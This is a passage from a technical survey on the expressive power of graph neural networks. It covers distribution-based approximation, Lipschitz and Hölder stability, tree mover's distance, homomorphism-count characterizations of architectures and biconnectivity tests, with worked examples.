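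The law limits only networks that average or level off, not message passing in general. For $n\ge2$, exactly half of the graphs on $n$ nodes have an even number of edges. This property respects color refinement, so for every $n$ some network computes it on graphs with up to $n$ nodes. But no single network that meets the four conditions can compute it for every size, because the probability of a "yes" stays at one half instead of approaching 0 or 1. Without the conditions, one layer is enough. Each node computes its degree, the readout adds up the degrees, and an arbitrary output function checks whether half the total is even.

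It does apply to networks with random labels, since the random labels can serve as the random features. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Abboud and colleagues, which allows a different network for each graph size.

Random graphs with more structure show another difference between separating nodes and extracting something useful about them. Suppose a social network has two groups of equal size, in which two people are friends with probability 0.6 if they are in the same group and 0.2 otherwise. In a large network of $n$ people, the groups are easy to see, but everyone has about $0.4n$ friends, so all neighborhoods look nearly the same. Keriven, Bietti and Vaiter (2021), in *On the Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Large Random Graphs*, show that, in the limit of large graphs, message passing without node features can't separate such groups. Color refinement very probably gives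 almost every person a different color, but the colors reflect accidental differences in degree rather than the groups. With unique node identifiers, graph neural networks become universal on several models of random graphs, including most models with groups like these.

### Approximation on a distribution

A definition can also include the distribution explicitly. *Graph Learning Should Move Beyond Restrictive Views of Spectral and Message-Passing GNNs* does this to compare message passing with *spectral* networks, which come from signal processing. A spectral network represents a graph by a matrix $S$, such as the adjacency matrix, and uses its eigenvectors, the vectors that $S$ only scales, each by a factor $\lambda$ called its eigenvalue. To filter the node features, the network writes them as a sum of multiples of eigenvectors, multiplies each term by $H(\lambda)$, where $H$ is a trainable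 function, and adds the results.

If $H$ is a polynomial, this amounts to message passing. Multiplying the features by the adjacency matrix replaces each node's value with the sum over its neighbors, so a polynomial of degree three combines the results of up to three rounds of neighbor sums. Spectral networks with continuous filters separate exactly the same graphs as color refinement, even when the filters aren't polynomials, as with $H(\lambda)=\sin\lambda$. Any two graphs have only finitely many eigenvalues between them, so some polynomial comes as close as we like to $H$ at all of them. If a spectral network separates the two graphs, so does a close enough polynomial version. The theorem requires that message passing can multiply by $S$ in a fixed number of layers. Without this restriction, $S$ could encode the solution to the isomorphism problem.

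The polynomial may be different for each pair of graphs, so the paper adds a definition that fixes the network in advance. Let $Q$ be a probability distribution over graphs, and let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be two families of functions on them. Then $F_2$ fails to approximate $F_1$ on $Q$ if

$$\exists f_1\in F_1\ \ \exists\varepsilon>0\ \ \forall f_2\in F_2:\quad \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{q\sim Q}|f_1(q)-f_2(q)|>\varepsilon.$$

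The essential supremum, written ess sup, is the smallest bound that the error exceeds with probability zero. It is the worst-case error, ignoring events of probability zero.

The paper then gives a distribution on which the two kinds of filter differ. Each $n$ has probability $2^{-n}$, and the corresponding graph is the complete graph with $n+1$ nodes, each with the feature $1/(n+1)$. Every node has $n$ neighbors with the same feature, so a neighbor sum multiplies the feature by $n$, and $n$ is the relevant eigenvalue. A single layer with $H(\lambda)=\sin\lambda$ and a sum readout outputs $\sin n$. With polynomial filters and ReLU, the output is a polynomial in $n$ once $n$ is large enough. This polynomial either grows without limit or is constant. In both cases the essential supremum of the error is at least 1, because the values of $\sin n$ stay between −1 and 1 and come arbitrarily close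 to both.

The paper concludes that message passing can't approximate the continuous filters either, but this holds only if AGGREGATE and COMBINE are ReLU networks or something similar. If COMBINE can be any function, each node can count its neighbors and multiply its feature by the sine of the count, and the readout is exactly $\sin n$. This is a version of the earlier example, in which a ReLU network can't follow $\sin x$ on the whole real line. The difference comes from the functions inside the layers, not from the use of eigenvectors.

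If the eigenvalues of all graphs in the distribution lie in one bounded interval, a single polynomial is close to $H$ for all of them, and the difference between the filters disappears. Dividing each entry of the adjacency matrix by the square roots of the two nodes' degrees, for example, keeps the eigenvalues between −1 and 1 on every graph. The proof also needs a limit on the size of the features, because its error bound grows with that size.

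On a countable sample space of graphs, the definition depends only on which graphs have positive probability, not on how common each one is. Replacing $2^{-n}$ with $2\cdot3^{-n}$ or $1/(n(n+1))$ would give the same result, because every complete graph would still have positive probability.

With continuous features, events of probability zero can affect whether a network can approximate a function. Under the earlier definition, no continuous network could approximate the function that is 1 if two connected nodes have equal features and 0 otherwise. If the features are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, they are equal with probability zero, so a network that always outputs 0 approximates the function perfectly under this definition.

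The answer for the complete graphs is different if we measure average error. Let $x=1/(n+1)$ be the feature of a node and $s=nx$ the sum over its neighbors. A unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-kx)$ gives $x\,\mathrm{ReLU}(n-k)$, and the sum over all nodes is $\mathrm{ReLU}(n-k)$. A weighted sum of such units with different values of $k$, plus a constant, can match $\sin n$ exactly for $n=1,\dots,N$ and stay constant after that. The error is then zero for $n\le N$ and at most 2 for $n>N$. With probabilities $2^{-n}$, the average error is at most $2\cdot2^{-N}$, so $N=8$ brings it below 0.01. With probabilities $1/(n(n+1))$, the bound is $2/(N+1)$, which reaches 0.01 at $N=199$. ReLU networks with polynomial filters can therefore make the average error as small as we like on either distribution, but the size they need depends on how common the large graphs are.

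## Keeping similar graphs close together

Separation only asks whether two outputs differ, not by how much. Ten of the 18 survey respondents wanted an expressive network to do more, namely to map similar graphs to proportionately similar vectors. To make this exact, we need a distance $d(G,H)$ between graphs. We can then ask a network $N$ to meet one of these conditions for all $G$ and $H$:

$$\text{isometry:}\quad \lVert N(G)-N(H)\rVert=d(G,H)$$

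$$\text{Lipschitz:}\quad \lVert N(G)-N(H)\rVert\le C\,d(G,H)$$

$$\text{bi-Lipschitz:}\quad c\,d(G,H)\le\lVert N(G)-N(H)\rVert\le C\,d(G,H)$$

The constants $c$ and $C$ are positive. The upper bound keeps similar graphs close together, but a network that always outputs 0 also satisfies it. The lower bound ensures that the network separates any two graphs whose distance is positive. The ratio $C/c$ measures how much the network distorts distances, and it is 1 for an isometry.

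We can't expect a network to be an isometry, even if it separates all non-isomorphic graphs. Let $d$ be the *edit distance*, the number of edges we have to add or delete to turn one graph into the other. The four-node path is one edit away from the four-cycle, from a triangle with a fourth node attached, and from a three-node path with a separate fourth node. Any two of these three graphs are two edits apart. If a network preserved these distances, the path's vector would be the midpoint of every pair of the other three vectors, but no point can be the midpoint of every pair among three different points.

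### Why edit distance doesn't fit message passing

Subramonian and colleagues use four small graphs to show that color refinement doesn't follow edit distance. The six-cycle is another example. Adding an edge between two opposite nodes raises their degrees to three, and after two rounds of refinement no node has the color it had in the six-cycle. Two separate triangles are four edits from the six-cycle, yet all their nodes have the same color as the six-cycle's nodes. A network that matches color refinement therefore distinguishes the six-cycle from the graph one edit away but not from the two triangles. No message-passing network can distinguish the six-cycle from the two triangles, so none satisfies the lower bound for edit distance, whatever $c$ is.

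The upper bound can fail as well. Suppose a graph consists of a star with 1,000 leaves and one isolated node, every node has the feature 1, and each of two layers adds the neighbors' values to a node's own value. Adding one edge between the isolated node and the center raises the sum over all nodes by 2,006, and this increase grows without limit as the star gets more leaves. Subramonian and colleagues treat it as unknown whether a single Lipschitz constant exists on infinite sample spaces, but this example shows that none exists for edit distance and plain sums.

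Limiting how much the output can change matters for privacy, for example. To hide whether two people in a social network are connected, one can add random noise to the output in proportion to the largest change that a single edge can cause. If that change has no upper bound, no fixed amount of noise is enough.

For a lower bound to be possible, the distance has to be zero whenever color refinement can't separate two graphs.

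### The tree mover's distance

Chuang and Jegelka (2022), in *Tree Mover's Distance*, built a distance of this kind from the messages that nodes receive. It takes three steps:

1. Unroll message passing at each node into a *computation tree*. The root is the node itself, its children are the node's neighbors, their children are the neighbors' neighbors, and so on to depth $L$.
2. Compare two trees by adding the distance between the root features to a weight $w$ times the lowest cost of matching the subtrees below the roots. The cost of matching two subtrees is their own distance, calculated in the same way. If one root has fewer children, fill the gaps with *blank trees*, which are single nodes with feature 0.
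3. Match the computation trees of $G$ with those of $H$ at the lowest total cost, again using blank trees if one graph has fewer nodes.

With all features 1, $w=1$ and depth 2, each tree in the four-node path and the star is a root with its neighbors. The path's roots have 1, 1, 2 and 2 children, and the star's have 1, 1, 1 and 3. Each missing child adds 1, so the best matching gives a distance of 2. The distance from the four-node path to the three-node path is 3, because one root with two children must be matched with a blank tree.

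If $L$ rounds of color refinement separate two graphs, their distance at depth $L+1$ is positive. For GIN with $L$ layers, Chuang and Jegelka also prove an upper bound. If the function in layer $l$ has the Lipschitz constant $K_l$, and $K_{L+1}$ belongs to the readout, then

$$\lVert N(G)-N(H)\rVert\le K_1K_2\cdots K_{L+1}\cdot \mathrm{TMD}(G,H),$$

where $\mathrm{TMD}$ is the tree mover's distance at depth $L+1$, with weights taken from the ratios of neighboring numbers in Pascal's triangle. For one layer the weight is 1. The one-layer network with $b=-3$ from earlier gives 0 for the path and 1 for the star, within the bound of 2. The layer functions should map 0 to 0, because a layer that always outputs 1 has the Lipschitz constant 0 but still lets the readout count the nodes.

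Unlike edit distance, the tree mover's distance can give far more weight to deleting an edge at the hub of a star than to deleting one at the end of a path. Chuang and Jegelka's bound on the effect of deleting an edge grows with the size of the computation trees at its two ends. They also trained GINs on MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, and found that the differences between the networks' outputs correlated strongly with the tree mover's distance.

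The theorem gives only the upper bound, so two graphs that are far apart could still have almost the same output.

### Graphs and their limits

*Fine-grained Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks* (Böker, Levie and colleagues, 2023) addresses the other direction and covers graphs of every size. It uses *graphons*, symmetric functions $W(x,y)$ that take two points between 0 and 1 and return a number between 0 and 1. To turn a graph with $n$ nodes into a graphon, we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into $n$ equal pieces, one per node, and set $W(x,y)$ to 1 if $x$ and $y$ lie in the pieces of connected nodes and to 0 otherwise. Graphons also include the limits of growing sequences of graphs.

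Color refinement also works on graphons. After one round, a point's color is the share of all points that are its neighbors. After each further round, its color records how much of the interval its neighbors of each color take up. Each graphon then has a distribution of colors, and we can compare two distributions by how much of one must be moved, and how far, to match the other.

This distance depends on how large an edit is relative to the graph, whereas the edit distance is 1 whenever a single edge is deleted. Deleting one edge from a triangle moves it by about 0.22 after one round. Deleting one edge from the complete graph on 1,000 nodes moves it by 0.000002, since two nodes in a thousand lose a thousandth of their possible neighbors.

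For message passing that divides each sum by the number of nodes, Böker and colleagues prove that two graphs are close in this distance if and only if all networks with limited depth and limited Lipschitz constants give them similar outputs. One direction is again an upper bound on the difference between outputs. In the other direction, for every $\varepsilon>0$ there are a depth $L$, a Lipschitz constant $C$ and a $\delta>0$, the same for all graphs, such that two graphs are at most $\varepsilon$ apart if every network within these limits gives them outputs at most $\delta$ apart.

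However, the theorem depends on every network within the limits, not just one. In an experiment with random graphs of 30 nodes, distances between the outputs of untrained networks followed the graph distance more closely as the networks got wider. This fits the theorem because a wide untrained network amounts to many random networks side by side.

The distance also divides by $n$, so it puts large sparse graphs close to graphs with no edges. The metric of Amran and colleagues covers sparse graphs too, but they prove only that small changes in the graph under this metric cause small changes in the output, and they give no Lipschitz constant.

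Böker and colleagues prove the second direction by contradiction, using compactness, so the proof doesn't show how $\delta$ depends on $\varepsilon$. The gap between outputs could shrink in proportion to the distance between the graphs or, say, to the tenth power of that distance.

### How fast the gap shrinks

Davidson and Dym (2024), in *On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks*, measure this rate. A network is *lower-Hölder* with exponent $\alpha$ if

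$$c\,d(G,H)^{\alpha}\le\lVert N(G)-N(H)\rVert$$

for some $c>0$. The exponent 1 gives the lower half of the bi-Lipschitz condition. With larger exponents, nearby graphs may end up much closer than they should. If $c=1$ and two graphs are 0.01 apart, the guaranteed gap is 0.01 for $\alpha=1$ but only 0.000001 for $\alpha=3$.

No single ReLU network with sum aggregation satisfies such a bound for all multisets, because none is injective on multisets. Davidson and Dym therefore choose the weights at random and require the bound to hold for every pair of multisets on average over the weights. This is close to pairwise separation, since different weights may separate different pairs.

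The multisets $\{\!\{-\varepsilon,\varepsilon\}\!\}$ and $\{\!\{-2\varepsilon,2\varepsilon\}\!\}$ are $2\varepsilon$ apart. Suppose we sum $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-b)$ over the elements of each, with $b$ drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1. The two sums are equal whenever $b$ lies outside the interval from $-2\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ this happens 98 percent of the time, and otherwise the sums differ by at most 0.01. The root-mean-square gap is about 0.0012. Making $\varepsilon$ 100 times smaller makes this gap 1,000 times smaller, because the gap is proportional to $\varepsilon^{3/2}$.

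Smooth activations such as the sigmoid are injective but can do much worse here. The multisets $\{\!\{0,4\varepsilon,5\varepsilon\}\!\}$ and $\{\!\{\varepsilon,2\varepsilon,6\varepsilon\}\!\}$ have the same sum and the same sum of squares, so the terms in the sigmoid's Taylor expansion cancel up to second order, and the gap between the two outputs shrinks like $\varepsilon^3$. With more elements, more terms can cancel, and for multisets of up to $n$ elements the exponent is at least $n$.

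Depth makes this worse. Davidson and Dym prove that, when the distance between graphs is measured with the tree mover's distance, the exponent of a sum network with $K$ layers is at least $1+(K+1)/2$ with ReLU activations and at least $2^{K+1}$ with smooth ones. For three layers, these bounds are 3 and 16.

A node can avoid this problem by sorting the numbers it receives, multiplying them by weights $b_1, b_2,\dots$ and adding the results. The first two multisets then give $\varepsilon(b_2-b_1)$ and $2\varepsilon(b_2-b_1)$, so the gap between them is proportional to $\varepsilon$. Davidson and Dym built a network called SortMPNN on this idea and proved that its average exponent is 1 at any depth, even with width one.

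They then trained several networks to classify pairs of trees whose leaves carry features like $\pm\varepsilon$ and $\pm2\varepsilon$. Three rounds of color refinement separate the trees, and GIN can separate them in theory. In the experiment, GIN and Graph Convolutional Networks both scored 50 percent, the same as guessing, while SortMPNN scored 100 percent.

### Bounds from both sides for one network

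*FSW-GNN* (2024), which became a chapter of Sverdlov's 2026 thesis, goes further and proves a two-sided bound for a single network with fixed weights. Its layers also sort, but they use the sorted values to describe each neighborhood as a distribution. The maximum neighborhood size therefore doesn't have to be set in advance, as it does in SortMPNN, which pads every neighborhood to that size.

One of the distances in the theorem compares graphs through a soft matching. Let $A$ and $B$ be the adjacency matrices of $G$ and $H$, which have $n$ and $m$ nodes with features $x_i$ and $y_j$. Then

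$$d(G,H)=|n-m|+\min_S\Big(\lVert AS-SB\rVert_1+\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert_1\Big),$$

where $S$ ranges over the nonnegative matrices whose rows each sum to $1/n$ and whose columns each sum to $1/m$. For the six-cycle and the two triangles, we can spread every node evenly over all six nodes of the other graph. Every entry of $S$ is then $1/36$, every entry of $AS$ and $SB$ is $2/36$, and the distance is 0, as it should be for graphs that color refinement can't separate.

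The theorem covers graphs with at most $n$ nodes and features from a closed and bounded set. With $n$ layers and enough width, almost every choice of weights gives a network that matches color refinement and is bi-Lipschitz for this distance. The same holds for the tree mover's distance if no node has the feature 0, because an isolated node with that feature would look like a blank tree.

The proof relies on the output being piecewise linear in the features. Both $|x|$ and $x^2$ are zero only at 0, but $x^2/|x|$ gets arbitrarily small near 0, so $x^2$ has no lower bound of the form $c|x|$ with $c > 0$. By contrast, if a nonnegative piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces is zero only at 0, it rises from 0 with a positive slope in both directions.

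Sverdlov tested FSW-GNN on tasks in which information has to travel $r$ steps. In one, the graph is a cycle, and one node has to output the label, out of five possible labels, of a node $r$ steps away. On this task and two others with different graphs, FSW-GNN was the only network tested that scored 100 percent at every $r$ up to 15. It began to fail beyond about 20. The theorem guarantees a positive $c$ but doesn't give its size, and Sverdlov notes that the constants may get worse with depth.

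### Stability or expressive power?

One can object that this describes stability, not expressive power. Expressive power concerns what some network in an architecture can do, and if one network separates two graphs by $10^{-20}$, another network in the same architecture can multiply the first network's output by $10^{20}$.

For the upper bound, I think the objection is right, since a network that ignores its input satisfies it perfectly. The lower bound implies separation and adds a minimum gap, but that gap matters only if a computer can use it. For example, two stars could have centers with the feature 0 and leaves with the features from the sigmoid example, with $\varepsilon=0.001$. A network that applies the sigmoid to each feature and adds the results separates them by less than $10^{-9}$. The sums are close to 2, and 32-bit numbers keep only about seven significant digits, so the gap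 disappears in rounding. Multiplying the output by a billion afterwards can't restore it, because that would enlarge the rounding errors too. A first layer with weights near 1,000 would separate the stars easily, but training would have to find those weights from a difference that is lost to rounding.

Still, a two-sided bound is of little use unless we know the size of its constants. On any finite set of graphs, every network that matches color refinement is bi-Lipschitz for the distances above, because finitely many pairs have a smallest positive ratio between output gap and graph distance. This includes a GIN whose output gaps are only $10^{-20}$. The condition is stronger than injectivity only if features vary continuously or graphs can grow without limit. Otherwise we have to compare the values of $C/c$, which depend on the particular network, so comparing architectures also requires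 fixing the depth, the width and how the weights are chosen.

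## Detecting properties and counting patterns

Some users of graph neural networks care less about separating all graphs than about a particular feature of them. A chemist may need to know how many six-atom rings a molecule has, or which bonds would split it in two if broken. Two further definitions of expressive power are therefore based on which patterns an architecture can count and which properties it can detect.

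Detecting properties and counting patterns can both be defined using the relation $G\sim_{\mathcal A}H$, which holds when no instance of $\mathcal A$ separates $G$ from $H$. An architecture *determines* a quantity $q$ if $G\sim_{\mathcal A}H$ always implies $q(G)=q(H)$. For a yes-or-no property, $q$ is 1 or 0. Message passing doesn't determine the number of triangles, because it can't separate the six-cycle from the two triangles.

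### Homomorphism counts

A *homomorphism* from a pattern $F$ to a graph $G$ maps each node of $F$ to a node of $G$ so that adjacent nodes of $F$ go to adjacent nodes of $G$. If the nodes have labels, the labels must match. Two nodes of $F$ may go to the same node of $G$. The *homomorphism count* $\hom(F,G)$ is the number of such maps.

A single node has $n$ maps into a graph with $n$ nodes, and a single edge has two maps for every edge of the graph. A star with $d$ leaves has $\sum_v \deg(v)^d$ maps, because when the center maps to a node $v$, each leaf can map to any neighbor of $v$.

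A tree with $t$ nodes has $6\cdot2^{t-1}$ maps into the six-cycle and the same number into the two triangles. In either graph, the first node can go to any of six places, and each further node has two choices because it is joined to one already placed. A triangle has no maps into the six-cycle, where no walk returns to its start in three steps. It has 12 maps into the two triangles, since the first node has six choices, the second has two and the third has one.

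Lovász proved in 1967 that the counts from all patterns determine a graph: if $\hom(F,G)=\hom(F,H)$ for every $F$, then $G$ and $H$ are isomorphic. The identity behind this, in the form that Dell, Grohe and Rattan (2018), in *Lovász Meets Weisfeiler and Leman*, give it, is

$$\hom(F,G)=\sum_{F'}\mathrm{surj}(F,F')\cdot\mathrm{sub}(F',G).$$

Here $\mathrm{sub}(F',G)$ is the number of copies of $F'$ in $G$, and $\mathrm{surj}(F,F')$ is the number of homomorphisms from $F$ that cover every node and edge of $F'$. If $F$ is a three-node path, $F'$ can be the path itself or a single edge, and $\mathrm{surj}(F,F')=2$ in both cases. The four-node path contains two three-node paths and three edges, so it has $2\cdot2+2\cdot3=10$ homomorphisms from $F$. The star with three leaves contains three of each, so it has $2\cdot3+2\cdot3=12$.

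The largest $F'$ in each sum is $F$ itself, so we can solve the equations from the smallest pattern upward to find the number of copies of every pattern. If two finite graphs $G$ and $H$ agree on all homomorphism counts, each therefore contains a copy of the other, so they are isomorphic.

### What counts from trees determine

Computing counts from arbitrary patterns is NP-hard, so Dell and colleagues studied counts from simple patterns only. They proved that two graphs have the same counts from all trees exactly when color refinement doesn't distinguish them. In *Caterpillar GNN*, Černý (2025) credits this equivalence to a 2010 paper by Dvořák.

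The proof uses the computation trees from the last section. A map that sends the root of a tree $T$ to a node $v$ corresponds to a map from $T$ into the computation tree of $v$ that keeps every node at its depth. The color of $v$ determines its computation tree, so the color counts of a graph determine the number of maps into it from every tree. Conversely, these numbers determine the color counts. After one round, for example, a node's color is its degree, and the numbers of maps from stars with 0, 1, 2 and more leaves are the sums $n$, $\sum\deg(v)$, $\sum\deg(v)^2$ and so on. Enough of these sums determine the list of degrees. The first three sums are 4, 6 and 10 for the four-node path, and 4, 6 and 12 for the four-node star.

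Color refinement can therefore check in $O((n+m)\log n)$ time whether two graphs have the same homomorphism counts from every tree. Dell and colleagues knew only of quadratic-time algorithms for computing the count from a single given tree.

Two graphs have the same counts from all cycles exactly when their adjacency matrices have the same eigenvalues, with the same multiplicities. For higher WL tests, the relevant measure is *tree width*, which grows as a graph becomes less like a tree. Trees with at least one edge have tree width 1, cycles have 2, and four mutually connected nodes have 3. For $k\ge2$, $(k+1)$-WL distinguishes two graphs exactly when their counts differ for some pattern of tree width at most $k$. For example, four mutually connected nodes have $8\cdot24=192$ maps into the rook's graph and none into the Shrikhande graph. 3-WL still can't separate the two graphs, because it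 only detects differences in counts from patterns of tree width at most 2.

### Describing an architecture by its patterns

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman*, turned these results into a definition. The *homomorphism expressivity* of an architecture $\mathcal A$ is a family of patterns $\mathcal F$ with two properties:

1. $G\sim_{\mathcal A}H$ holds exactly when $\hom(F,G)=\hom(F,H)$ for every $F$ in $\mathcal F$.
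2. For every pattern $F$ outside $\mathcal F$, there are graphs $G$ and $H$ with $G\sim_{\mathcal A}H$ but $\hom(F,G)\ne\hom(F,H)$.

The first property alone does not determine $\mathcal F$. For message passing, the family of trees and the family of forests both satisfy it, because the count from a forest is the product of the counts from its trees. The second property requires $\mathcal F$ to contain every pattern whose count the architecture determines, so for message passing $\mathcal F$ is the family of all forests. One architecture is then at least as powerful as another exactly when its family contains the other's.

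Zhang and colleagues worked out the family for several architectures. For the earlier method of marking each node in turn and running message passing each time, the family contains the patterns that become forests when we delete one suitable node. Marking $k$ nodes at once allows $k$ deletions. Local 2-GNN stores a vector for every pair of nodes and updates it from the pairs formed by replacing one of the two nodes with one of its neighbors. Its family consists of the patterns we can build from paths by attaching further paths under certain nesting rules.

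The carbon skeletons of decalin (two fused rings) and bicyclopentyl (two rings joined by a bond) show how the families differ. The table also includes three triangles joined in a chain by two edges, and four mutually connected nodes.

| Architecture | Decalin | Bicyclopentyl | Chain of three triangles | Four connected nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing | No | No | No | No |
| One marked node | Yes | No | No | No |
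| Local 2-GNN | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3-WL | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two marked nodes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Deleting one of decalin's two shared atoms opens both rings, while bicyclopentyl's rings have no atom in common and need two deletions. The chain needs three. (The theorem about marked nodes holds as stated only for connected patterns. Two separate triangles need two deletions, but their count is the square of the count from one triangle, so a single marked node is enough.)

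In the k-WL order, the networks with one marked node and Local 2-GNN are both stronger than 1-WL and no stronger than 3-WL. Comparing the families shows that Local 2-GNN is strictly stronger than the networks with one marked node and identifies a pattern that accounts for the difference. It also shows that networks with two marked nodes and 3-WL are incomparable, since each determines a count that the other doesn't.

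Every pattern outside an architecture's family also yields a pair of graphs that the architecture can't separate. Zhang and colleagues build the pair from the pattern with a version of the Cai-Fürer-Immerman construction, which we used earlier to get the six-cycle and the two triangles from a triangle.

A finite list of patterns can't always replace these infinite families. *Expressive Power of Deep Homomorphism Networks over Relational Databases* (2026) reports that no finite list of homomorphism counts determines whether a graph has an isolated node. Suppose one graph has eight nodes of each degree 0, 4 and 5, another has eight nodes of each degree 1, 2 and 6, and edges in both join only nodes of equal degree. A single node has 24 homomorphisms into either graph, an edge has 72, and a three-node path has 328, but only the first graph has isolated nodes. Counting four-node trees distinguishes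 these two graphs, but any longer finite list fails to distinguish some other such pair. One small network can still detect isolated nodes in graphs of every size, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-\deg(v))$ is 1 at isolated nodes and 0 everywhere else.

### From maps to copies

A chemist wants the number of rings, not the number of ways to fold a ring into a molecule. The two are related, because the equations above also express the number of copies as a sum of homomorphism counts. For the four-node path,

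$$2\,\mathrm{sub}(P_4,G)=\hom(P_4,G)-2\hom(P_3,G)+\hom(K_2,G)-\hom(K_3,G),$$

where $P_3$ and $P_4$ are paths with three and four nodes, $K_2$ is an edge and $K_3$ is a triangle. The patterns on the right are all the *homomorphic images* of the path, meaning the graphs we get by merging nodes that aren't connected. Merging the two ends gives the triangle.

The formula gives $48-48+12-0=12$ for the six-cycle, which has six four-node paths, and $48-48+12-12=0$ for the two triangles, which have none. Message passing therefore can't count the copies of a four-node path in a graph, although it determines the number of maps from that path to the graph. It can count three-node paths because all their images are trees.

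Zhang and colleagues prove the general rule that an architecture determines the number of copies of $F$ exactly when its family contains every homomorphic image of $F$. This explains why 3-WL can count cycles with up to seven nodes but not eight. The pattern of four mutually connected nodes has tree width 3, which puts it outside 3-WL's family. A closed walk needs at least eight steps to cover all six of its edges, because each node has three edges and two edges have to be used twice. The eight-cycle therefore has this pattern as a homomorphic image, and shorter cycles don't.

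A network with one marked node determines the total number of five-cycles in a graph, but not the number through a given node. Merging two non-adjacent nodes of a five-cycle gives a triangle with one extra edge attached. If the given node is the free end of that edge, deleting it leaves the triangle, so the network can't determine the count. In an experiment with networks of about equal size, the one with a marked node had normalized errors of 0.003 and 0.005 when it counted three- and four-cycles through each node, and 0.092 and 0.082 for five- and six-cycles. Local 2-GNN, which determines all four counts, had errors of 0.010 and 0.023 for five- and six-cycles.

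### Two newer networks

Černý uses patterns to describe a network that is deliberately weaker than message passing. A *caterpillar* is a tree that becomes a path when we remove its leaves. Caterpillar counts give the same information as coloring each node by its degree and counting the walks with each sequence of colors. The caterpillar's central path follows a walk, and $d$ leaves attached to one of its nodes multiply the count by $\deg(v)^d$, where $v$ is the node the walk visits at that step. If we instead count trees that become a path within $h$ rounds of leaf removal, we get the same information as counting walks colored by $h$ rounds of color refinement. With $h=0$ these are plain walk counts, and as $h$ grows, their expressive power approaches that of message passing.

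The number of colored walks can grow exponentially with their length. The network keeps only a subset, at most n walks of each length for a graph with n nodes, from which it can reconstruct the statistics of the rest. It therefore often needs fewer hidden nodes than message passing. All its versions are less expressive than 1-WL, the lowest level of the k-WL hierarchy, so the hierarchy cannot distinguish between them.

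In *On the Expressive Power of GNN Derivatives*, Eitan, Eliasof and colleagues (2025) run message passing, compute how its outputs change with each node's input feature, and pass these derivatives to a second network. If three layers each multiply the features by the adjacency matrix $A$, the derivative of a node's output with respect to its own input is the node's diagonal entry in $A^3$, which is the number of three-step walks from the node back to itself. Adding these entries over all nodes gives the homomorphism count of a triangle, which distinguishes the two triangles from the six-cycle.

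Taking a derivative at one node singles that node out, much as marking does. With derivatives at $k$ nodes at once, the architecture can compute the counts from every pattern that becomes a forest after $k$ nodes are deleted, and possibly from other patterns too. On sparse graphs, this can take less computation than marking because many derivatives are zero. In a graph with 10,000 nodes and at most four neighbors per node, a node's output after three layers depends on at most 53 nodes, so at most 530,000 of the 100 million first derivatives are nonzero.

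*The WidthWall* (2026) uses homomorphism counts to characterize networks on hypergraphs, in which one edge can join more than two nodes.

### Cut nodes and cut edges

Like a cut edge, a *cut node* leaves a graph in more separate pieces when removed. *Biconnectivity* is about finding cut nodes and cut edges. *Rethinking the Expressive Power of GNNs via Graph Biconnectivity* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) proposes it as a test of expressive power, with three tasks of increasing difficulty: decide whether a graph has a cut node or cut edge, find all of them, and recover the tree that shows how they link the remaining pieces. A classical algorithm solves all three in time proportional to $n+m$, about the same amount of computation as one message-passing layer, so one might expect networks to solve them too.

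Message passing can't even detect whether a graph has a cut edge. Bicyclopentyl has one, the bond between its rings, and decalin has none, but color refinement can't distinguish the two. Giving each node its counts of connected patterns doesn't help either, whichever finite set of patterns we choose. We can lengthen the rings in both graphs until they are longer than any of the patterns, and then each pattern occurs equally often at corresponding nodes.

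Some networks pass. One marks each node in turn, as above, but also exchanges information between the marked copies in every layer. It identifies all cut nodes and cut edges, at about $n$ times the cost of message passing. 3-WL identifies them as well. To lower the cost, Zhang and colleagues proposed a version of color refinement in which each node receives the colors of all nodes along with their distances:

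$$c_v^{(t)}=\mathrm{HASH}\big(\{\!\{(d(v,u),\,c_u^{(t-1)}):u\in V\}\!\}\big).$$

If $d$ is the length of the shortest path, this finds all cut edges but not all cut nodes. If $d$ is the resistance distance, it finds all cut nodes. In the experiment, an answer counted only if it was right for the whole graph. A network that receives both distances scored 100 percent on both tasks. Without resistance distances, it scored 100 percent on cut edges and 83.3 percent on cut nodes. GIN scored 63.1 percent on cut edges and 53.9 percent on cut nodes.

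### Do the distances give away the answer?

Cui and colleagues criticized this network in the earlier version of their paper because the resistance distances already reveal the cut edges. They likened this to label leakage, in which a model's input reveals the answer it is supposed to predict. They also objected to crediting networks for pattern counts that the networks had not computed themselves.

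The criticism is right for cut edges and resistance distances. Resistance distances also nearly reveal cut nodes, since $v$ separates $u$ from $w$ exactly when the distances from $u$ to $v$ and from $v$ to $w$ add up to the distance from $u$ to $w$. In a three-node path, for example, the middle node is at distance 1 from each end, and the ends are at distance $1+1=2$ from each other. But a node receives only its own distances, not the one between $u$ and $w$, so the network still has to do some computation to identify cut nodes.

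The criticism doesn't apply to shortest paths. The two ends of any edge are at distance 1, whether or not it is a cut edge, so the network has to combine the distances to many nodes to find cut edges. In decalin, an atom next to a shared atom has one atom at distance four, while the corresponding atom in bicyclopentyl has two. This difference separates the molecules in one round, although neither list of distances directly identifies a cut edge. The networks that exchange information between marked copies are given no distances, and neither is 3-WL, so biconnectivity can serve as a test even without precomputed distances.

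The distance networks require much more computation than the classical algorithm for finding cut nodes and cut edges. For a graph with 1,000 nodes and 2,000 edges, the classical algorithm takes on the order of 3,000 steps, while computing all shortest paths takes on the order of two million and computing the resistance distances takes up to a billion. Zhang and colleagues reply that the distances have to be computed only once and that this takes negligible computation compared with the network. That is a fair defense of the method for someone who wants accurate predictions, but it doesn't show that the layers themselves found the cut edges, as a claim about the architecture requires.

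The current version of Cui and colleagues' paper cites the biconnectivity paper only in a list of more expressive architectures, and its main text doesn't repeat the criticism.

Even without the dispute over distances, biconnectivity is a narrower test than a pattern family. Both 3-WL and the network that exchanges information between marked copies solve all three tasks, so the test ranks them equally. *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman* likewise argues that tests based only on cycles cover one part of what a network can do, whereas a pattern family determines every pair of graphs the architecture separates.

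## How the ranking of architectures depends on the definition

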